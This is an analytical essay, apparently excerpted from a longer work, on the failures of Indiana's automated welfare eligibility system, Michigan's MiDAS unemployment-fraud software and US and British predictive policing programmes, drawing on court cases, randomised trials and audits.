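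In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year contract with a group of companies led by IBM. The Indiana governor's office (2006) promised taxpayers "a billion dollars of savings", nearly half of it from administration. The administrative saving was the difference between the estimated costs of modernising the system with IBM ($1.6 billion) and having the state do the work itself ($2.1 billion). The saving was smaller compared with keeping the old system. Indiana Daily Student's *Plan pays contractors $1.16 billion to IBM to upgrade state's welfare process* (2006) gives the state's estimate of that saving as $341.6 million by 2017, while a case study by IBM gives about $380 million over ten years.

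About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to the contractors' call centres. Previously, each caseworker looked after a set of families, met them in person and guided them through the forms. Under the new system, software put tasks into a statewide queue, so a client who rang twice would speak to two different people. State employees still formally made the final eligibility decision in every case, according to the Indiana governor's office.

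Applicants in the new system had an interview, usually by telephone, and then received a checklist of documents to send in. The ACLU, the civil liberties group that later challenged the process in court, says the agency could ask for as many as 20 to 30 documents. Clients also had to resubmit papers that county offices already held, because the system needed scanned copies. If a document was missing at the deadline, the agency refused the application or stopped the benefit and gave the client a standard explanation, such as "failure to cooperate in verifying income".

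The call centres fell behind almost immediately. Wu and Meyer, drawing on a book by the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, report about 11,000 unprocessed documents in December 2007 and nearly 283,000 lost ones by early 2009. If the contractors lost a client's bank statement, the client got the same refusal as someone who had never sent one. This is a shifted burden of proof, in which the person must disprove the system's finding instead of the organisation having to prove it. The burden was particularly hard to meet here because the refusal letter did not identify the missing document.

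NPR's *Automating Inequality*, an interview with Eubanks, describes how Omega Young received a letter in autumn 2008 asking her to renew her Medicaid. She rang to say she was in hospital with ovarian cancer and could not make the appointment. The state cut off her benefits for failure to cooperate, and she also lost her food stamps and free transport to medical appointments. She died on 1 March 2009, and her appeal succeeded the next day.

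### What happened to enrolment

Eubanks counts a million refusals in the first three years, 54% more than in the previous three. But Indiana's unemployment rate more than doubled in the recession and applications surged, so refusals would probably have risen under any system. SIAM News' *Automating Inequality* (2018), a review of the book, reports that the combined rate of wrong awards and wrong refusals rose from 5.9% to 19.4% between 2006 and 2008, and that most of these errors were wrong refusals. WFPL's *Indiana rewarded for reducing food stamp errors* gives a much lower federal figure for food stamp errors, 7.1% in 2009. That rate covers people the state paid too much or too little, so it may miss those who wrongly got nothing.

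Wu and Meyer provide the best evidence. IBM's system reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties, with 48% of the caseload, before the state halted the expansion in January 2009. The economists could therefore compare counties with and without the system, before and after its arrival, using records of nearly 3 million recipients. In simplified form, they estimated

log *y* = county + month + β*D* + γ*X* + ε.

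Here *y* is the number of people enrolled in a county in a given month, *D* is 1 once the county has the new system and 0 otherwise, *X* describes the county's population, and ε is random error. The county term accounts for lasting differences between counties, and the month term accounts for anything that affected the whole state, such as the recession. β is then the effect of the new system, but only if enrollment in the two groups of counties would otherwise have followed the same trend, as it had for years beforehand.

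A year after the system was introduced, enrolment was 15% lower for food stamps, 24% lower for cash welfare and 4% lower for Medicaid than it would otherwise have been. Medicaid enrolment was still 2% lower four years after the state abandoned the system, although the Medicaid estimates are the least certain of the three.

A fall in enrolment does not prove that the refusals were wrong, because tougher paperwork might remove people who should never have received benefits. But two of the study's other findings make that unlikely to be the main explanation. First, among people who received all three benefits before the change, cash welfare enrolment fell by 11.5% over three years, food stamps by 4.2% and Medicaid by almost nothing. The difference probably reflects how often they had to prove their eligibility, which was every six months for cash welfare but usually only once a year for Medicaid.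 Second, the people who dropped out of food stamps in the automated counties were poorer and more often disabled than those who dropped out elsewhere. Among new applicants, however, better-off people were more likely to give up, which is closer to what supporters of strict paperwork would want.

### What the contract measured

The contract was more than 160 pages long and included financial penalties for poor accuracy, with stricter error limits than the state had applied to its own staff. But the Indiana Supreme Court's *State of Indiana v. International Business Machines Corporation* (2016) explains that those limits would apply only once the system was running in every county, which never happened. Other targets, many of them for speed, did take effect. A target for speed alone can reward mistakes, because a refusal closes a case as quickly as an approval does. Wu and Meyer report that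 call-centre workers sometimes recommended premature refusals to make their work look timely.

The contractors often missed their speed targets. Government Technology's *Indiana Welfare Automation Project* says that before the change, the counties approved 85% of applications within 30 days, and that afterward federal officials complained of growing delays.

Indiana began with a pilot in 12 mostly rural counties in October 2007, which gave it a chance to validate the system. Problems appeared at once, but the state added 27 counties in March 2008 and 20 more that May. In October, a senior official gave IBM mostly nines and tens out of ten in a satisfaction survey, and in December Daniels called the new system "far better than what preceded it".

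Three months later, a new head of the welfare agency sent IBM a list of 36 problems, including lost mail, inaccurate data and long waits. IBM replied that many did not relate to anything the contract measured, but agreed to work on them. Federal Medicaid officials then wrote that people were losing coverage inappropriately and that the state was breaking federal rules. In October 2009 Indiana cancelled the contract, less than three years into its ten-year term.

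The Indianapolis Business Journal describes the replacement as a "hybrid" that kept the call centres, scanned documents and website but brought back face-to-face help. The food stamp error rate fell to 2.6% in 2010, according to WFPL, and state officials credited the hybrid. That supports the view of the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who reviewed the case for SIAM News and thought the main failure was organisational and the computing was little more than a web interface and a standard database. The hybrid also cost more, and IBM and the state had failed to agree on a price for it.

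### The Indiana court cases

Indiana and IBM sued each other in 2010. "Neither party deserves to win this case," the trial judge said, according to Law360 (2012). He found that the state had not proved a serious enough breach by IBM, and ordered it to pay IBM $52 million in total. In 2014, an appeals court disagreed about the breach. The court's chief judge wrote that the contract's purpose was to serve poor people in a way that complied with federal law, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Appeals court*.

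The Indiana Supreme Court also ruled against IBM, relying on the contract's own performance standards. IBM argued that the fault lay with the state's plan to end face-to-face meetings. The court answered that IBM presumably would not have signed the contract if it had thought the plan unworkable, so the court did not have to decide whether the plan was a good one. Louisville Public Media (2017) reports that a judge then set damages at $128 million, less about $50 million that the state owed IBM. In a final ruling, the Indiana Supreme Court (2019) let stand $125 million in direct damages, which went to the state rather than to the families who had lost benefits.

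Clients had more success with a separate case about the refusal letters. In *Perdue v. Gargano* (2012), the Indiana Supreme Court followed *Goldberg v. Kelly* and held that "failure to cooperate" was too vague to satisfy the Constitution, and that the agency had to give the facts behind each refusal. Otherwise, as an earlier federal court had put it, "many of the mistakes that will inevitably be made will stand uncorrected". The state argued that clients should read the letter together with the original checklist, but a client who had sent everything on the checklist could not learn from it why the agency had refused them.

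The court also let the state deny food stamps to someone who *failed* to cooperate. The clients had argued that federal law allowed denial only when someone *refused* to cooperate. The judges held that Sheila Perdue, a disabled client, was entitled to reasonable help with her application, but not necessarily to a caseworker.

### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan's unemployment rate peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis. According to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, the state cut spending by $3 billion between 2009 and 2011, while its unemployment agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion. State auditors also found that under the old human system, the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and that it had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

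In 2011 Michigan cut unemployment benefits from a maximum of 26 weeks to 20 and set aside money for software to detect fraud. The software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), cost more than $47 million and went into use in October 2013. Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges*, the fullest account of how it worked, says that the state's unemployment agency also laid off hundreds of employees who had investigated fraud.

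MiDAS compared what claimants and employers had reported. Employers reported pay by the quarter, but eligibility was decided week by week, so the software divided the quarter's pay by 13, which produced some of the mismatches. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before his employer laid him off at the start of February. The agency averaged this to about $724 a week and treated him as having earned that amount in the weeks when he was out of work and claiming benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a similar average.

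Mismatches also arose when a claimant and an employer gave different reasons why a job ended. Lawyers for the claimants say that the software automatically accepted the employer's account, although employers have a reason to dispute claims because they help fund the benefit through a tax. Carmelita Colvin's former employer, a cleaning company, reported that she had quit, but she thought it had laid her off. At a hearing years later, the company admitted relying on second-hand accounts from two other workers.

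After a mismatch, MiDAS put a questionnaire in the claimant's online account, which many people checked only while they were receiving benefits. If nobody answered within ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud, explains Steve Gray, a law professor who ran a clinic for claimants, in Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess*. A letter followed, often to an old address, because the software reviewed claims from as far back as 2007. The claimant had 30 days to appeal before the agency could take money from their wages and tax refunds.

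The bill was for the original benefit, a penalty of 400% of that benefit, and interest. Someone who had received $10,000 would owe $50,000 before interest. Kohl, a law professor who has represented claimants, writes in the article *Automated Stategraft* that this was by far the highest penalty in the country.

Brian Russell, an electrician, learned of the accusation only when the state took $11,000 from his tax refund. He called the agency repeatedly. State auditors found that about 90% of calls to its line went unanswered in one month of 2014. When he finally reached someone, they told him he had missed the deadline to appeal. A law clinic eventually got the charge dismissed, but by then he had declared bankruptcy, gone without some of his diabetes treatment and moved into a friend's basement.

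### Warnings from the appeals

Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a Detroit Free Press investigation, describes other sources of error. Some records had not transferred properly from the agency's 30-year-old computer. MiDAS also could not read faxed forms that staff had scanned into a separate system, so a claimant could answer every question on time and still appear not to have replied.

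Judges who heard appeals quickly noticed the errors. In April 2014 one of them dismissed a case against Robert Kester, a landscaping worker. The agency's representative confirmed that Kester had truthfully reported quitting his job, and the judge blamed a glitch in MiDAS. Other judges reached similar conclusions that summer. Consultants working for the state mentioned the problem with old records in a May 2014 report, though they mostly praised the system's efficiency. The agency let the software keep making fraud findings until August 2015.

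Appeals therefore corrected individual cases without changing the process that produced them. An agency that tracked why it lost could have used those early rulings to validate the process at little cost. The data problem also caused mistakes that, at least initially, favoured claimants. The agency paid Gregory Saltzman for months although he had not registered for work as required, then accused him of fraud for taking the money.

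### How many findings were wrong

The agency reviewed its fraud findings under pressure from Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman. According to Michigan Public's *State review*, the system had flagged 53,633 cases. The agency first re-examined 22,427 findings that software alone had made and concluded that 20,965 of them, or 93%, were not fraud.

A second group of about 28,000 findings had "some level of staff involvement". The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the results halfway through that review. Undark reports that the error rate was slightly lower for findings with human review and that the agency reversed about two-thirds of its findings overall.

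| Findings | Human involvement | Number reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review, 2016 | None | 22,427 | 93% |
| Second review, by May 2017 | Some | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Findings with human review, as Undark reports them | Some | Not stated | 44% |
| All findings, 2013–2015 | Mixed | About 50,000 to 60,000 | About two-thirds |

These figures fit together reasonably well. If 93% of 22,427 findings and 44% of 28,000 were wrong, that makes about 33,000 errors in 50,000 findings, or 66%. However, the agency has acknowledged that most of its cases had no human review at any stage, whereas the 2017 release implies that this was true of fewer than half. If most were fully automated, the automated cases it reviewed later must have had an error rate below 93% for the total to come out at two-thirds. Either way, Kohl's statement that 93% of more than 60,000 findings were wrong applies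 the result of the first review too widely.

Human involvement may have helped, but it may not fully explain why the error rate was half as high, because nobody assigned cases to staff at random. For example, cases may have reached an employee because the claimant had answered the questionnaire, and those cases would differ from the rest whatever the employee did.

In the second group, 72% of the reversals involved wages that the agency had averaged over a quarter, a practice that the US Department of Labor later disallowed. Without those cases, the agency would have reversed about 1,900 of 14,454 findings, or 13%. Most of the errors that remained despite human involvement therefore seem to have come from a bad rule, which an employee who followed it would repeat. In another 15% of the reversals, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new. A check of that kind before the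 accusation might have prevented it.

A reversal does not always mean the claimant was innocent. The agency dropped the wage-averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers did not. Some of those claimants may have worked while claiming benefits, but the agency had accused them without evidence of it.

The reviews also do not show whether MiDAS was less accurate than the investigators it replaced, because there is no similar review of the investigators' findings. MiDAS did accuse more people. Kohl says it produced more fraud findings in two years than the agency had handled in either of the two preceding decades. Gray put fraud at only 2 to 3% of benefits paid, a rate so low that most flags would be false positives even under a fairly good rule.

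### Penalties as income

Penalties and interest went into a state fund that grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Michigan's legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the budget. False accusations account for only part of this growth, since some findings were correct and the agency had previously neglected to collect penalties at all. But Kohl says the fund passed $69 million about a year after MiDAS started.

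In the cost model, *s* was therefore negative, as it is for an insurer that profits from wrongly refusing a claim. Having a caseworker check a decision would have cost the agency money, whereas a wrongful demand for $50,000 stood unless the person appealed successfully. The money was often hard to collect, because many of the accused had few assets. Only 13% of the reversed cases in the 2017 release led to a refund, and the refunds averaged roughly $800.

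The incentive may help explain why the warnings of 2014 had so little effect. A system that wrongly *paid* tens of thousands of people $50,000 each would probably not have run for nearly two years. The incentive does not prove intent, however, and the officials and contractors who testified in the court cases did not admit responsibility.

### Rules that nobody voted on

The legal scholar Danielle Citron described this kind of failure in *Technological Due Process* (2008), five years before MiDAS went into use. She argued that when agencies automate, the code determines the outcome of a case, even where it differs from the written rules. Programmers inevitably change rules when they translate them into code. A new regulation normally goes through a public process in which people can object to it, but neither the public nor the courts can easily review a change made in software.

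Michigan's software, MiDAS, contained several such rules. It treated ten days without a reply as enough to establish fraud, which normally requires a deliberate falsehood. It also favored the employer's account over the claimant's and assumed that people earned the same amount every week. Michigan's legislature had voted to fund fraud-detection software but had not debated those assumptions. As of 2020, the agency had still not published details of how the system worked.

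It is less clear that programmers were to blame. The company that built MiDAS maintained that the system did what the state intended, and the agency also averaged wages in cases its staff handled, so managers may have chosen the rules. Citron's concern about public review applies either way, but her point about programmers' discretion fits Michigan less well. Calo and Citron later wrote in *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) that agencies automated notably to contain costs, and that wrong rules got into benefit systems more often through mistake or inattention than by design.

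Citron also thought that the balancing test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* suits software badly. Working out how a complex system reaches its decisions is expensive, and the expense may look excessive in one claimant's case even though the same flaw can affect thousands of people. Wage averaging accounted for nearly 5,000 reversals in the first half of Michigan's second review alone, so an investigation far too expensive for Grifka's claim would have been a small expense per claim if spread across all of them.

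Citron was too pessimistic about hearing officers, at least in Michigan. She warned that they tend to presume computers are infallible, but Michigan's judges spotted the problem within months. The claimants' difficulty was getting a hearing at all.

### Repayment and the Bauserman settlement

Since August 2015, trained staff have made every fraud finding in Michigan, contacting the claimant or employer when they need more information. In 2017 the agency promised in a federal court settlement to keep human review, and legislators cut the penalty from 400% to 100% and required better notices. The agency reported repaying $21 million.

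Refunds did not cover what people had lost in the meantime. More than a thousand of the accused had filed for bankruptcy, and others had lost homes or jobs. Colvin, who had a degree in criminal justice, missed out on a job with a county sheriff's office because of the fraud charge. A judge dismissed her case in 2020, nearly six years after the accusation.

A separate class action in the state courts, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, sought damages for such losses. It began in 2015 and ended in January 2024 with a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees. By then the agency had decided to replace MiDAS. It hired the consultancy Deloitte for an estimated $78 million and planned to have the new system working by 2025.

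Some people got neither a refund nor a share of the settlement. If a claimant missed the 30-day deadline, the agency treated the finding as final, even if its letter had gone to the wrong address. A law clinic told state senators in 2020 that the agency was still pursuing nearly 20,000 of the people MiDAS had accused. Kohl wrote in 2024 that the agency was still garnishing some of their wages.

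## Predictive policing in the United States and Britain

Predictive policing uses statistical models to forecast where crimes will happen, or who will be involved in them, so that police can act first. People whom Michigan wrongly accused of fraud usually found out eventually because the state took money from them. But when police software picks the wrong street, officers drive around it for twenty minutes and leave, and there is no decision for anyone to appeal. Researchers have run several randomised trials of predictive policing, more than Indiana or Michigan did for their benefit systems, but the departments that bought the software rarely asked for such evidence.

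### From analysts' maps to aftershocks

Crime clusters in a few places. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) cites a study of Seattle in which half of reported incidents over 14 years happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. Police departments have long employed analysts to map these hot spots so they can send extra patrols there, and this usually seems to work. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) cites a review in which 80% of such operations reported noteworthy reductions in crime or disorder. Predictive software should therefore be compared with an analyst's map rather than with random patrols.

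Mohler, Short and colleagues report in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* that analysts in Los Angeles spent 1.5 to 2 hours a day looking at recent crimes, mostly from the past week, and marking small clusters. An analyst in Kent, in south-east England, spent three to four hours a day, mostly studying where known prolific offenders lived and worked.

The best-known software, PredPol, grew out of a collaboration between the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles. It borrows a model of earthquakes, in which each tremor makes further tremors likelier for a while. Burglaries behave a little like this, since burglars often return to places they know. The model divides the city into squares 150 metres across and gives each one a crime rate

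λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*)).

Here μ is the square's background rate, estimated from the past year, and the *tᵢ* are the times of earlier crimes in the square. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes each crime triggers, and ω sets how fast the extra risk fades.

Suppose a square has a background rate μ of 0.01 crimes a day, with θ = 0.2 and ω = 0.1. A burglary today adds 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, which triples the rate to 0.03. After a week the addition has halved, leaving a rate of about 0.02. A second square with a background rate of 0.025 and no recent crime would rank below the first square today and above it next week. Nobody can observe which crimes triggered later ones, so the program starts with guesses for μ, θ and ω and uses them to calculate how likely each crime is to have triggered each later one. It then uses those probabilities to improve the estimates, and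 repeats both steps until the estimates settle. Officers receive a map of the 20 highest-scoring squares for their shift.

### Cheap licences and stretched budgets

The software saved little labour. In Los Angeles it replaced about two hours of one analyst's day in each police division. Its main attraction was the promise of preventing more crime with the same number of officers, at a time when many departments were losing funding.

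Predictive policing was also cheap to try. The National Institute of Justice, a federal research agency, funded seven departments to develop models in 2009 and paid for projects in Chicago and Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2011, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that Plainfield, a New Jersey city of about 54,000 people, agreed to pay PredPol $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for a second. Milpitas, in California, signed a three-year agreement for $37,500, after a discount for referring the software to another agency, according to the technology site Motherboard. In a 2014 survey of police departments, 38% said they were using predictive policing and 70% expected to do so within two to five years.

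A licence is only a small part of the cost. In the Los Angeles trial, officers in each division spent about ten hours a day in the software's squares. At $32 an hour, the average overtime rate in the Shreveport trial, that time would cost about $120,000 a year per division. But the officers were using spare time between calls, so the expense did not appear in anyone's budget. A department paying $15,500 for software would also have been reluctant to fund a trial costing several times as much.

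Tim Birch, head of research and planning at the Oakland police department, thought that PredPol could help an understaffed and underfunded force. In January 2015 he persuaded the mayor to set aside $150,000 for two years of it. Paul Figueroa, the assistant chief, worried that it would direct too much police attention to certain neighbourhoods in a city where police scandals had already damaged trust. After more research Birch agreed, and he withdrew the request that April. He accepted that the software might reduce crime, but thought that more stops of Black and Hispanic residents would do greater damage. In the cost model, that damage is an externalised error cost, which would never have appeared in the police budget.

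### The trials in Los Angeles and Kent

Mohler and his co-authors first tested accuracy. An analyst and the software each chose 20 squares per shift, and the researchers counted the crimes in squares that officers had not been told to patrol. The test covered 58 days in two parts of Kent and 234 days in the Southwest division of Los Angeles, half for the software and half for the analyst.

| Area | Crimes inside the software's squares | Crimes inside the analyst's squares | Expected from random squares |
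|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The software did better than the analysts in all three places, by margins that chance alone would not easily explain. The reason may be that the analysts focused on the previous night's crimes, while the software also used a full year of them. In Southwest, 97% of the software's squares stayed the same from one day to the next, compared with 27% of the analyst's. The trial compared the software with maps of the previous three and seven days, but not with a simple map of the previous year, so it is hard to know how much the aftershock calculation contributed, though the paper mentions earlier work in which similar models outperformed long-term maps of homicides.

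The second test was whether the software reduced crime. Over 510 days in three Los Angeles divisions, a random draw each day decided whether patrols used the software's map or the analyst's. The maps looked identical, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. At average patrol levels, time spent in the software's squares was associated with 7.4% less crime than the researchers would have expected without those patrols. The reduction associated with time in the analysts' squares was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

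This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the draw decided which map officers used but not how long they spent in the squares. That depended on how busy they were. Officers have less time to patrol on days with many crimes, so more patrol time could coincide with less crime even if the patrols prevented nothing.

The paper also does not test whether the software's patrols did better than the analysts'. It estimates 0.98 fewer crimes per 1,000 minutes of patrol for the software and 0.47 fewer for the analysts, with standard errors of 0.43 and 0.51. The difference of 0.51 has a standard error of about 0.67, so it could easily be chance. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 crimes of the relevant kinds on the 62 software days and 347 on the 62 analyst days. A true difference of a few per cent would have been too small to detect in those totals, so they do not show that the software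 had no advantage.

The paper discloses that two of its seven authors had founded PredPol and three more sat on the company's board of advisers. Another was a Los Angeles police officer who had championed the software. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to what works in criminal justice, nevertheless rates the programme "Promising". It describes the 7.4% as a statistically significant improvement on the analysts' patrols, but the paper never showed that it was. A police chief who relied on that rating would have overestimated the strength of the evidence.

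### Shreveport and Philadelphia

Shreveport's police built their own model, partly because they could not afford commercial software. The model used past crimes, calls about disorder and similar data to estimate the chance of a property crime in each block-sized square over the next month. The department randomly assigned three districts to use these forecasts and three to keep using maps of recent crimes, and both groups had money for overtime patrols. RAND, a research organisation, evaluated the trial, which ran from June to December 2012.

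Compared with the same months of 2011, property crime fell by about 40 offences per district with the forecasts and 24 without them. The difference of 16 had a standard error of 54. With only six districts, the trial had a good chance of detecting a fall of around 30% or more but not a smaller one, so its null result rules out only a large effect.

For the first four months, two of the forecast districts had 35% less property crime than their comparison districts. Then overtime fell from around 1,200 hours a month to 400 as commanders ran short of volunteers, and the advantage disappeared. The third forecast district, under a different commander, never had an advantage. Officers in the two successful districts credited the drop to focused patrols and better relations with residents, and said they already knew where the hot spots were. RAND warns that the early drop may also have been due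 to chance.

RAND's best estimate is that the forecast districts spent $193,000 on these operations, about 9% less than the $211,000 spent by the comparison districts. Nearly all of the difference came from officers working fewer hours. To count this as a saving, RAND had to assume that without the forecasts, officers in both groups of districts would have worked the same hours, and it had no earlier records to test this. Commanders had struggled to fill overtime shifts, so some of the saving may come from patrols that never happened.

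In 2015, Ratcliffe and his co-authors tested what officers should do with crime forecasts by randomly dividing 20 Philadelphia police districts into four groups. Software called HunchLab used past crimes, census data and the locations of bus stops and schools to choose three squares per district for an eight-hour shift each day. In one group, officers heard about the forecast squares at roll call. A second group added a marked police car that patrolled almost only those squares, a third used an unmarked car, and a fourth policed as usual. The experiment covered property crime for three months and violent crime for another three.

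Property crime in and around the squares was 31% lower with the marked cars, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21). Neither of the other approaches made a noticeable difference. Violent crime was somewhat higher with the marked cars, but so little occurred in the squares that the increase means almost nothing.

Even if the 31% reduction is real, it amounts to few crimes. The five districts that carried on as usual had 68 property crimes in the relevant places and hours over three months, or about one per district per week. A car on duty for 56 hours a week would therefore prevent roughly one crime every three weeks. The trial did not compare HunchLab's squares with an analyst's, and the researchers had restricted the software in ways that made it less accurate. For example, the software varied the squares slightly at random because officers in another city had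 got bored of returning to the same place.

### Lists of people

Some police departments forecast who would be involved in violence instead of where it would happen. In 2013 Chicago's police piloted a Strategic Subjects List of the 426 people whom a model rated most likely to be involved in gun violence, and referred them to local commanders for preventive action. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) compared them with statistically similar people who were not on the list. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved cases. Because people were not put on the list at random, the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure.

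Chicago expanded the system anyway. By 2016 more than 280,000 people had scores high enough to interest the police, according to the R Street Institute. Chicago ended the programme in 2019, and the city's inspector general criticised its unreliable scores, poor training and use of arrests that had never led to a conviction.

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used an algorithm to identify likely offenders, some of them children, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes, often at night. Former deputies said they were told to pressure people until they moved away or sued. Four residents sued, and in 2024 the office paid them $105,000, admitted violating residents' constitutional rights and agreed never to run such a programme again. People harmed by a bad list can at least tell that they were targeted, because the police come to their homes.

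Police also choose people by risk in focused deterrence. They warn the people most likely to be involved in violence and offer them social services and community support. The R Street Institute cites a review of two dozen evaluations in which most such programmes clearly reduced violence.

### What the buyers asked for

Few departments that bought place-based software seem to have tested it on their own streets. Beryl Lipton, a reporter at the public-records organisation MuckRock, asked more than 50 agencies known to have used predictive policing software for their records on it. None of those that replied could supply a validation study, though some sent scientific papers by PredPol's makers (Lipton 2020, *Policing by algorithm*). The lack of records does not prove that nobody checked, and at least one department, in Richmond, California, looked for an effect on crime and found none. But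 Los Angeles, one of the longest-standing users, had used the software for nearly eight years before it announced that it would start measuring effectiveness. Brian Bubar, a police captain in San Pablo, California, recalled that his chief introduced PredPol by saying it was going to reduce crime.

Much of the evidence in circulation simply compared crime before and after the software arrived. PredPol said that crime in Foothill fell by 13% in the first four months, but police statistics cited by Motherboard show falls of up to 16% in divisions that did not use the software. Atlanta's 2013 pilot offered a better comparison. Crime fell by 8% and 9% in the two zones with PredPol and rose in the others, though two zones are too few to rule out coincidence. The city then expanded the software to every zone.

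The Markup later ran the kind of check that a buyer could have demanded. It compared 23,631 predictions for Plainfield in 2018 with the crimes reported to the city's police. Fewer than 100 of the predictions, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime in type, place and shift.

That figure makes the software look worse than it was. It made 80 predictions a day for types of crime that happened about once a day, so the hit rate could not have gone much above 1.4% even if every crime had fallen inside a predicted square. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, where the software predicted twice as many crimes as the analyst, only about 1% of its squares contained one. A fairer measure is the share of crimes that the software predicted. In Plainfield it predicted 34 out of 336, or 10%, which The Markup considers only slightly better than throwing darts at a map.

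Plainfield's officers hardly used the predictions. Captain David Guarino said the money might have been better spent on the department's summer mentoring programme for children. Meanwhile, the company's website carried praise from a former Plainfield sergeant, who wrote that he had trained more than 100 officers to patrol the predicted squares.

### Why wrong predictions are hard to notice

If officers patrol a square where software predicted crime and nothing happens, either the prediction was wrong or the patrol scared the offender away. A Richmond police spokesman told Motherboard that his department's experience could mean the software had worked, because not much happened when officers were there, or that it had failed, because crimes sometimes happened anyway.

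Looking at squares that nobody patrolled avoids this problem, but it requires records of where officers went. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined 38 law enforcement agencies, and only Plainfield supplied more than a few days of such data. A department could also have left a random selection of squares off its officers' maps and counted the crimes there. That would have cost very little, and the researchers did something similar in Los Angeles.

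Complaints don't reveal the errors either. Residents won't know that software sent a patrol car somewhere other than their street. Someone stopped in a predicted square may complain about the stop, but probably won't know why the officers were there. In Michigan, appeal judges noticed the faulty fraud findings within months. Judges had no similar chance to notice faulty place-based predictions, because American associations of prosecutors and defence lawyers could not recall a single trial that had followed from one.

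These errors still do harm. The Markup cites research which found that Black and Latino boys stopped by police suffered more distress and later committed more offences. The criminologist David Weisburd, who had favourably reviewed an early paper by PredPol's founders, told The Markup that sending police to places without crime is destructive because bad things can happen when they arrive.

### Feedback loops

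Police records include only the crimes that police know about, and police learn of more crimes where they patrol. Critics argue that software trained on these records will keep sending officers to the same neighbourhoods.

Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 100 crimes a month. Residents report 40 in each, and a patrol discovers another 20 wherever it goes. If the first neighbourhood has more recorded crime this month, the software sends the patrol there. Next month's records then list 60 crimes in the first neighbourhood and 40 in the second, so the patrol returns every month although the two places are identical. For offences that only the police discover, such as drug possession, the records would list 20 in the first and none in the second. If the software used only residents' reports, it would count 40 in each and the loop would not start.

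Researchers at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group used Oakland's 2010 police records to simulate predictive policing of drug crime. A PredPol-style algorithm would have sent officers mostly to poorer neighbourhoods with large minority populations, where police had already been making drug arrests, although drug offences may have been just as common elsewhere.

PredPol replied that it leaves out arrests and drug crimes for this reason. That answers the Oakland simulation fairly well, since burglary victims usually call the police themselves. But it does not remove the problem entirely, because the model's crime data include incidents that officers discover as well as those that residents report, according to CrimeSolutions. Residents' reports are also uneven. In a federal survey, Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely than white and richer ones to report a crime. This may partly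 explain why The Markup found that the software's squares fell disproportionately in Black, Latino and low-income neighbourhoods across 38 jurisdictions. Bias from uneven reporting would persist even without a feedback loop.

Patrols can also reduce recorded crime by deterring it. In Southwest, the software's squares contained 4.7% of crimes when officers did not have the map and 3.9% when they did. This is consistent with deterrence, but the difference amounts to only eight crimes.

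Evidence on arrests is mixed. In 11 departments that shared their data, The Markup found that an area's arrest rate was the same on days when the software predicted a crime there as on days when it did not. *Data-informed predictive policing was heralded as less biased. Is it?* describes a 2018 study in which PredPol's founders and a colleague compared patrols of hot spots chosen by the software with patrols of hot spots chosen by analysts in Los Angeles. They say the software did not lead to higher arrest rates for minorities. But analysts work from the same police records, so both kinds of patrol could share the same bias. The loop is a serious risk for drug enforcement, where the police produce most of the data, but nobody has shown that it had much effect on forecasts of burglary or car theft.

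### Why departments stopped, and what replaced the software

Many departments gave up predictive policing software because they could not see a benefit. Milpitas left PredPol after one year of its three-year agreement, and Richmond cancelled its own agreement halfway through, in 2016. Palo Alto ended a three-year programme in 2019, and The Next Web's *Predictive policing AI is a bigger scam than psychic detectives* (2019) quotes a police spokesperson as saying, "We didn't get any value out of it." Officers in Elgin, Illinois, thought their own experience gave them similar predictions. When the department raised this, the company warned that the software might not work well in places with little crime.

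In Los Angeles, the inspector general found too little data to tell whether PredPol had reduced crime, and the department dropped it in 2020 amid public protest. Santa Cruz, where PredPol had started, banned predictive policing the same year. These decisions disrupted the departments little, because they could go back to their analysts' maps the next day. Indiana, by contrast, had moved most of its welfare staff to contractors before it discovered that its new system did not work.

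PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which sells gunshot detectors and patrol software, hired its engineers and took over its customers, but did not buy the code that made the predictions. The R Street Institute says that stand-alone products have largely disappeared in the United States, while prediction continues inside broader packages that combine crime data, cameras and facial recognition. That may make the predictions harder to test, because buyers have no separate product to evaluate. The institute is more positive about risk terrain modelling, which looks for features that tend to attract crime, such as vacant lots and liquor stores. In Newark, New Jersey, local groups used it to decide which vacant lots to turn into housing or well-lit green space, as an alternative to patrols.

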